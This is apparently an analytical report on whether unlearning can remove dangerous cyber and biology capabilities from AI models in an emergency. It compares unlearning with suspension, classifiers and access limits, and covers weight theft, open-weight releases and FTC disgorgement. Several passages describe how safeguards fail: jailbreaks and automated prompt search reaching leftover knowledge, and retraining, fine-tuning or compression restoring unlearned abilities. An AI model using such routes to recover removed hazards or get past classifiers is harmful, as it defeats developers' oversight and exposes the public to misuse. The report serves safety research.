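Knowledge of how such controllers communicate consists of thousands of facts from manuals, textbooks and online discussions, and a model can use many of them to work out the others. The engineers who maintain the equipment need most of the same facts as attackers. An unlearning method would have to find a boundary between what engineers need and what only attackers need, and there may not be one.

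Finding a flaw in the controller's software is a skill that a model learns from almost every program and bug report in its training data, including many that have nothing to do with controllers. Barez and colleagues consider such skills the hardest to remove because nobody could list the documents a model learned them from.

### Why attackers and repairers need the same skill

Suppose an online shop's software calculates the charge by multiplying an item's price by the quantity ordered. Someone reading the code wonders what would happen if the quantity were −3, follows the calculation, and finds that the shop would pay the customer. Finding this flaw takes exactly the same work whether the person is a programmer who then adds a line to reject negative quantities or a thief who then places the order.

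Attack and defense overlap even in the last step, because a programmer often has to trigger a flaw to prove that it is real, and again after the repair to check that it is gone.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the model's safety classifiers allow users to look for software flaws by default but block the development of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws. The card includes results from CyberGym, a test in which a model reads a short description of a known flaw in real software and tries to reproduce it. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 78.8% of the 1,507 tasks without safeguards and on 1.0% with them. Reproducing flaws is also part of fixing them, so the classifiers apparently block a good deal of useful work.

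A model can be good at finding flaws without being equally good at exploiting them. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's review of that later model's system card, reports that Opus 5 finds flaws about as well as Anthropic's stronger Mythos model but exploits them much less. This may only mean that exploiting flaws is harder, so the weaker model fails at it first. It doesn't show that a developer could remove the harder skill from a model that already has both.

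Anthropic also says it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and that any skill the model has at them probably comes from general improvement. If so, the same progress that improves a model's programming also makes it more capable of cyberattacks.

### Can a model rebuild what it has lost?

Barez and colleagues argue that even a successful removal may not last, because a capable model can rebuild the missing knowledge from harmless information it still has. A model that had lost everything about software attacks might work out an attack from basic programming concepts. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove those concepts too, but legitimate users need them.

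Barez and colleagues argue that a model may rebuild lost knowledge, but they don't measure this or estimate how often it happens. They also warn that a model that has lost one way of making a dangerous chemical might find another that is harder to detect, but they describe no experiment in which this happened.

How far the argument holds probably depends on whether a model can work out the missing knowledge by reasoning alone. A person can rederive a forgotten formula for the area of a triangle but has to look up a forgotten phone number.

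A model can mostly work out cybersecurity problems without having memorized the answers. Everything it needs to find the flaw in the online shop is in the code, and it can run the program to check its answer. Details of known flaws in particular products mostly have to be memorized, but losing them matters little if the model can find new flaws.

Specialised biology contains more facts that a model can't reliably deduce from a textbook. For example, how a particular protein behaves often has to be measured in a laboratory. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are consistent with this, since they could use the missing information only when a prompt supplied it. However, they were fairly small, and a larger model might infer more.

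Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) describes tests of a much more capable model. Biology specialists assessed whether it could help with weapons, and found it good at combining published research but weak where the work needed a new approach. If unlearning removed a rare finding from such a model, the model would probably struggle to work it out again. It could still look the finding up if it had web access and the finding was published.

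Rare facts are also only part of what could help an attacker. In the laboratory trial with 153 beginners, AI helped most with growing cells, which is routine work in biology. A developer could remove every rare fact about dangerous viruses, and the model would still be able to help with growing cells. Removing that ability too would make the model less useful to biology students.

Unlearning is therefore more likely to work on specialised biological knowledge than on cyber skills, especially if the model can't search for the removed information.

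### Blind spots in other safeguards

A model needs some understanding of a danger to avoid it. If a developer removed a model's ability to notice the online shop's flaw, the model would probably build more shops with the same flaw. Barez and colleagues call such gaps blind spots and conclude that keeping a model safe may require some of the knowledge a developer wants to remove.

Refusals could suffer in the same way. A model that lacks the information that a substance is poisonous has no basis for refusing a disguised question about it, or for warning someone who is about to inhale it. Similarly, Siddiqui and colleagues mention recent work suggesting that leaving all examples of an unwanted ability out of the training data can make the ability harder to control later, because the model has a less developed internal representation of it.

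A weaker refusal does little harm if the knowledge is gone, since the model has nothing dangerous to reveal. But unlearning usually leaves much of the knowledge in place, and the model might then fail to recognise a dangerous request that it could still partly answer. A developer who serves the model can reduce this risk by using a separate safety classifier to recognise such requests, because the classifier doesn't have to forget anything. The classifier would not stop the model from writing insecure code.

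Barez and colleagues also expect damage to accumulate when developers combine several safety methods or unlearn one thing after another, because each round starts from an already weakened model. If each round removed 2% of the model's remaining performance on some task, ten rounds would leave about 82% of the original performance. This matters for emergency use, since a developer who finds one dangerous ability may well find others. Barez and colleagues also suggest that models may become resistant to change after repeated unlearning and retraining, but they give little evidence.

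### The reduced cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.7

The closest known case in a released frontier model is Claude Opus 4.7. On releasing the model in April 2026, Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities during training, that is, to lower them relative to the model's other abilities.

The table compares Opus 4.7 with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The cyber scores come from the system card, as summarised in thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, and the programming scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*.

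| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 (complete working attacks on a browser component) | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |
| SWE-bench Pro (ordinary programming) | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |

In programming, Opus 4.7 closed about 45% of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If it had done the same on CyberGym, it would have scored about 78%. It scored 73%, so by this rough estimate the reduction might have lowered its score by five points.

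A successful reduction would produce a pattern like this, but so could several other things, including uneven improvement across skills. On a virology test, Opus 4.6 scored 0.483, Opus 4.7 scored 0.5 and Mythos Preview scored 0.574. Opus 4.7 covered only about a fifth of the distance between the other two models, even though Anthropic had not announced any reduction in biology.

The scores also vary between reports. An unofficial copy of the Mythos Preview system card, *Section 3*, lists Opus 4.6 at 67% on CyberGym, seven points lower than in the table. Since scores for the same model can differ that much, a gap of one or even five points means little.

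Some cyber results even improved. According to thezvi, Opus 4.7 got partway to a working browser attack in 45.2% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for Opus 4.6. The later system card for Opus 4.8 gives a lower figure for Opus 4.7, which got at least partway in 35.2% of attempts, but this still suggests progress.

Anthropic has not published the method. It may have left out some training data, given the model less practice at cyber tasks, penalised success at them, or used something close to unlearning. It also hasn't released a version of Opus 4.7 without the reduction, so outsiders can't tell how good that version would have been at cyberattacks or programming. The 11-point gain in programming doesn't prove the reduction was harmless, because the gain might have been larger without it. The published scores also don't show whether further training would easily bring back any lost skill.

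In addition to the reduction, Anthropic released the model with safety classifiers, which had a much clearer effect. With the classifiers on, the CyberGym score fell from 73.1% to 7.1%, and the model made no progress on any of the browser attacks.

It is unclear whether Anthropic continued the practice. The cyber chapter of its system card for Opus 4.8 mentions no such reduction. Without safeguards, the model produced complete browser attacks in 8.8% of attempts, up from 1.2% for Opus 4.7. On ExploitBench, which counts how many of 16 attack-building abilities a model shows, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.45, compared with 3.66 for Opus 4.7 and 9.90 for Mythos Preview. On another test, in which models must find and exploit flaws without hints, it was roughly level with Opus 4.7.

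Anthropic says it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, but that doesn't settle the question either, since leaving out special training is different from actively reducing a skill. Cyber skill kept rising in any case, and thezvi puts Opus 5's rate of complete browser attacks about halfway between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos.

### Measuring the loss to legitimate users

Barez and colleagues list the usual checks for side effects, which measure how well the model predicts ordinary text, follows instructions and answers general-knowledge questions. All of these checks can miss severe damage to the model's knowledge of a subject closely related to the one the developer removed.

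A small drop in a model's overall score can hide a large loss in one subject. On a general-knowledge test that covers 50 subjects equally, a fall in the virology score from 80% to 30% lowers the overall score by one percentage point if the other scores stay the same. Yi-34B's scores changed in roughly this way after RMU. CIR's very small side effect has the same weakness as evidence, because its developers measured it on ordinary encyclopaedia text.

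A better test would score subjects separately according to how closely they relate to the removed skill. For hazardous virology, it might start with routine virology, then cover the rest of biology, then medicine and chemistry, and finally unrelated subjects. Shilov and colleagues did part of this when they removed biology from a small model and checked medicine and chemistry separately. Each group needs enough questions, because a model that usually gets 80% right can easily score four points higher or lower by chance on a 100-question test.

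The most direct test would measure how much help professionals lose when the skill is removed. Researchers could randomly give them either the original model or the altered one and compare the results. Factual questions are not enough, because people use models to get work done. For cyber skills, the tasks should include finding and confirming security flaws as well as writing ordinary programs, since a model could keep its programming score and still become much less useful to defenders.

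Users may not notice when an unlearned model gives a fluent wrong answer, whereas they know when a classifier has blocked them. Testers should therefore count wrong answers separately from refusals and check whether professionals notice the errors.

The comparison also has to isolate the step that caused the damage. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that when safety training lowers a model's performance, most of the loss comes from restricting its abilities rather than from teaching it to follow people's intentions. This is hard to test because developers usually do both in the same stage of training. To measure the damage from unlearning, a developer should save a copy of the model immediately beforehand, run the same tests on both versions, and publish both sets of scores.

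## Would unlearning work as an emergency measure?

With today's methods, unlearning would be a poor first response to an emergency. Preparing and checking it would probably take days, and the developer would have to suspend or restrict the model in the meantime. Unlearning could still be worth doing later to repair a model that the developer serves, but it can't change copies that other people already have.

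### The argument for it

Li and colleagues argue for unlearning because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't have. A classifier leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, where the next jailbreak may reach it, and a suspension takes the whole model away from everyone. Unlearning would remove only the dangerous knowledge and keep the model in service. Li and colleagues would let approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, keep using the original model.

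Researchers tested unlearning against an automated attack that searches for text that will make a model answer. The attack got the original Yi-34B to answer two hazardous questions in fewer than 50 steps each. After unlearning with RMU, the model still produced gibberish at 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one specialised chip. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers only one kind of attack and two questions.

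Fabien Roger makes a similar argument in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. He points out that a company can almost never tell whether an account belongs to a student or a professional hacker, and that its own staff may misuse a model too. If the information were removed from the weights, none of these people could extract it. By the same reasoning, someone who stole the weights would not get the dangerous knowledge, although neither Roger nor Li and colleagues make that argument.

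But Roger is arguing for better methods, and thinks current ones are much closer to refusal training than to removing knowledge. He also says that even after perfect removal, a model could still apply permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose, or use forbidden information that it works out for itself or finds in the prompt.

### What the argument assumes

For unlearning to work in an emergency, five things have to be true:

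- The developer can specify the danger.
- Removal is fast.
- Someone can verify that it worked.
- The damage to useful abilities is tolerable.
- The developer controls every copy of the model.

#### Specifying the danger

At the start of an emergency, a developer may know only that certain prompts produced alarming answers, and has to guess how far the problem extends beyond them. The forget set has to be broad enough to cover the dangerous knowledge without removing knowledge people need.

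Unlearning does less harm to defensive work in some subjects than in others. Li and colleagues think a developer could remove the history of biological weapons programmes from a model without much harm to work on countermeasures, but they are less hopeful about cybersecurity.

#### Verifying the result

Retraining an unlearned model is a good way to look for hidden knowledge, but if the model recovers little, there are several possible explanations. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes retraining attacks on unlearned versions of four models. In 16 versions, accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by more than five percentage points. Unlearning had substantially changed 14 of these without wrecking them. Versions that unlearning had barely changed recovered almost nothing because they had lost almost nothing. Three wrecked versions of one model also recovered very little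 because they could no longer answer much.

A developer in a hurry could mistake either kind of failure for success. To avoid this, the developer has to check that the model's score on hazardous knowledge fell, check that the model still works, and try to bring the knowledge back.

Convincing an outsider that a model has unlearned something is harder still. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that even retraining from scratch can't demonstrate unlearning to an outside observer. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) proposes an audit in which the same version of the model must pass four checks: the deleted records no longer show signs of having been in the training data, the change was aimed at those records, the model is still useful, and its calculations are numerically valid.

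This audit would be a much better basis for trust than a company's own announcement. But it is designed to check whether records were deleted, not whether dangerous abilities were removed. Auditors would also first need a model retrained without the data to show that the measurements work, and nobody would have a retrained version of a leading model in an emergency.

#### Tolerating the damage

Methods that resist relearning may do more damage to a model's general knowledge. *SAUL* (2026) compares several methods on Zephyr-7B, each adjusted to bring the WMDP score close to guessing. The model then scored 53.5% on general knowledge with one method and 41.4% with another that was designed to resist relearning. Li and colleagues had measured 58.1% for the same model before unlearning. If that figure is comparable, the method designed to resist relearning removed about half of the model's advantage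 over guessing, and the other removed about a seventh.

The damage also depends on the subject in ways that are hard to predict. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of economics from Zephyr-7B, the model's score in econometrics, which they wanted to keep, fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%. When they removed knowledge of international and professional law, the model's score in jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. A developer might discover such damage only by testing the altered model.

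### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a developer learns at 9 am on a Monday that a jailbreak gets its served model to give expert help with a dangerous area of biology. The times in this table are fairly optimistic assumptions. They depend on specialists being available at once, people working in shifts through the night, and the tests not including trials with human participants, which could take weeks.

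| Assumed hours | Work |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Staff confirm the report and check whether older models give the same help |
| 4–28 | Specialists decide what to remove and build the forget set and retain set |
| 28–34 | Engineers run the unlearning at several settings and choose the best version |
| 34–58 | Testers look for residual knowledge with reworded questions, jailbreaks and retraining |
| 58–106 | Testers check the whole model again for safety and usefulness |

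The altered model would be ready at 7 pm on Friday. Changing the weights would take 6 of the 106 hours. If testers found too much remaining knowledge, a second round of unlearning and checking would add 30 hours and delay the model until 1 am on Sunday.

Changing the weights faster would therefore help very little. *GROM* (2026) presents a rapid, one-shot unlearning method, but even an instant update would only bring the finish forward to 1 pm on Friday.

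The last round of tests is long partly because it has to cover every compressed version that customers will use. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* found that compression can undo unlearning.

All of this assumes that hiding the knowledge is enough. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* accepts that it may be, depending on the attacker and how serious the danger is. But it argues that removing knowledge so that a determined attacker can't recover it takes computing power in proportion to how much of the model's internal structure has to change. UNDO, for instance, uses most of the computing power of full retraining, so the six hours could become weeks or months.

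The danger begins on Monday morning, and by hour 4 the developer would have to suspend the model, restrict access or block the whole subject with a crude filter. Unlearning could therefore keep the rest of the model in service only if one of the other measures worked first.

Preparation could change this. A developer could build forget sets for virology and other likely problem areas in advance, or even keep a tested, unlearned version of each model on standby and switch users to it within hours. This seems to me the most promising form of emergency unlearning, but it works only for dangers that the developer foresaw, and the developer would have to repeat the work for each new model. A model built with removable modules, as in GRAM, would have the same limitation.

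### Four scenarios

#### A jailbreak of a served model

Unlearning is most likely to work when the developer hosts the model, because an attacker can then only send it requests. The table compares unlearning with the alternatives, and the speeds are rough estimates.

| Measure | Speed | Coverage | Proof that it worked | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Days or longer | All users, but new jailbreaks may reach remaining knowledge | Weak, because a failed search doesn't show the knowledge is gone | Worse answers in nearby subjects |
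| Suspension | Hours | All users | Strong, because requests fail | Everyone loses the model |
| New classifier | Hours for a crude one, days or weeks for a good one | All users, but mainly known jailbreaks and similar ones | Good for the known jailbreak, weak for new ones | False alarms |
| Restricted access | Hours if the developer already verifies users | Everyone except approved users | Fairly strong, if the identity checks work | Most users lose the model or some abilities |

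A sensible developer would suspend or restrict the model first and then add a classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Unlearning could come later as an extra layer and might stop some requests that the classifier missed. However, *JPU* (2026) reports that jailbreaks still work on models after unlearning. Microsoft similarly found that adversarial prompts recovered most of the unlearned facts.

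Customers who fine-tune the model may also bring the knowledge back. Li and colleagues point out that a developer can unlearn after fine-tuning, immediately before serving the customer's version. But a developer with 1,000 such customers would then have 1,000 altered models to test.

#### Weights that may soon be stolen

Suppose the developer finds an intruder in its network who hasn't yet reached the weights. The developer can take the weights off connected computers, delete spare copies and withdraw employees' access, each of which might take hours. These steps reduce the risk of theft directly, and the developer can check most of them from its own records, but they interrupt service and research. Suspending the public service wouldn't help if the weights stayed on connected computers, and a classifier wouldn't help because a thief could run the stolen weights without it.

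Unlearning would take days, and the intruder might get the original weights in that time. It would also have to cover backups and any unaltered copy kept for approved users. Even an intruder who got only the altered weights could retrain them to restore the removed knowledge.

Unlearning would be more useful before any intruder appeared. If 1,000 computers ran the altered model for the public and ten ran the original for approved users, the developer would need to guard only those ten most closely. Theft of the altered model would still be serious, but the thief would need the right data and some expertise to recover the dangerous knowledge.

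#### Weights already stolen

Once a thief has the weights, none of the four measures affects the stolen copy. Unlearning or suspending the developer's version would hurt legitimate users without stopping the thief. It might still be justified if other people were misusing that version.

Suspension could even do harm if defenders were relying on the model to find and fix software flaws before the thief exploited them. The better responses are outside the model, such as warning likely targets, asking cloud companies to look for anyone running the stolen copy, and protecting the systems it could help attack.

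#### An open-weight release

A developer that finds the danger before publishing the weights has time to try unlearning, and every copy will include the change. Unlearning may prevent misuse by people who run the model without modifying it, but Li and colleagues say that malicious users can easily restore the knowledge.

Postponing the release is quicker and covers everyone while it lasts, but researchers and other legitimate users have to wait. The developer could also run the model on its own computers and give access only to vetted partners. A classifier published alongside the weights would protect only users who chose to run it.

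After publication, the developer can offer an unlearned version, but malicious users can keep the original. Publishing both versions might also help them, since anyone could compare the two sets of weights to see what the developer had changed.

### Model disgorgement

The law already has a rough parallel to emergency unlearning in model disgorgement, in which a regulator makes a company give up a model because of the data it was trained on. *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly to mean reducing or eliminating the effects of improperly used data on a model, with as little loss of performance as possible.

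The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has generally ordered deletion, a blunter approach. It first did so in 2019, according to the law firm Mintz (2024), when it ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived from illegally collected Facebook data. In January 2021 it gave Everalbum 90 days to delete models developed with improperly obtained user data. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement calling this decision "an important course correction", because the FTC had previously let offenders keep such technology. Later cases involved an education company that had used children's data, as CyberScoop reports, and Amazon's Ring, which had to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

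The FTC may be losing interest in this remedy. On 30 March 2026, it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas over photos and other data that OkCupid had shared with a third party. The order bars the companies from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose personal data (Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection*, 2026). The same day, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He did not rule them out, but said "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem" (Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*).

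Clarifai, the facial-recognition company that had received the photos, says it deleted about three million of them and the models it had trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that the company certified the deletion of the photos to the FTC on 7 April and told a congresswoman's office on 16 April that it had deleted the models, so the public evidence that the models are gone is the company's own statement.

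These cases show that a regulator can make a company destroy a model, but they are a weak precedent for emergency unlearning. Deleting a whole model is closer to a permanent shutdown than to removing one ability. A 90-day deadline is far too long for an emergency. And the FTC acted because of how companies had obtained or used data, whereas a model can learn dangerous skills from lawfully used textbooks.

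Disgorgement also has a different aim from emergency unlearning. It is meant to remove the influence of particular data, which *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls "untraining" to distinguish it from removing a capability. In a misuse emergency, the developer wants something close to making the model deliberately worse on chosen examples, which Achille and colleagues don't count as forgetting.

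Their survey lists five kinds of method, but only two can work on a finished model that nobody prepared for disgorgement. One is retraining without the data, but the new model may behave differently enough to disrupt products built on the old one. The other is unlearning. Its faster methods estimate the data's influence less accurately, so they need more random noise to cover their errors, and the noise makes the model less accurate. An emergency would push a developer towards these faster methods.

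### Has any developer done it?

No developer appears to have publicly reported using unlearning in response to an incident. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues listed removing dangerous capabilities as a possible deployment correction, but gave no example of a company that had done it. Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills, but did so before release.

Faster alternatives are probably the main reason for the lack of public cases of emergency unlearning. A company can switch off a dangerous model in hours, and once a classifier blocks the known jailbreak, the company has less reason to risk damaging the model through unlearning. A developer could also have used unlearning without announcing it, since its customers would notice only a new version of the model.
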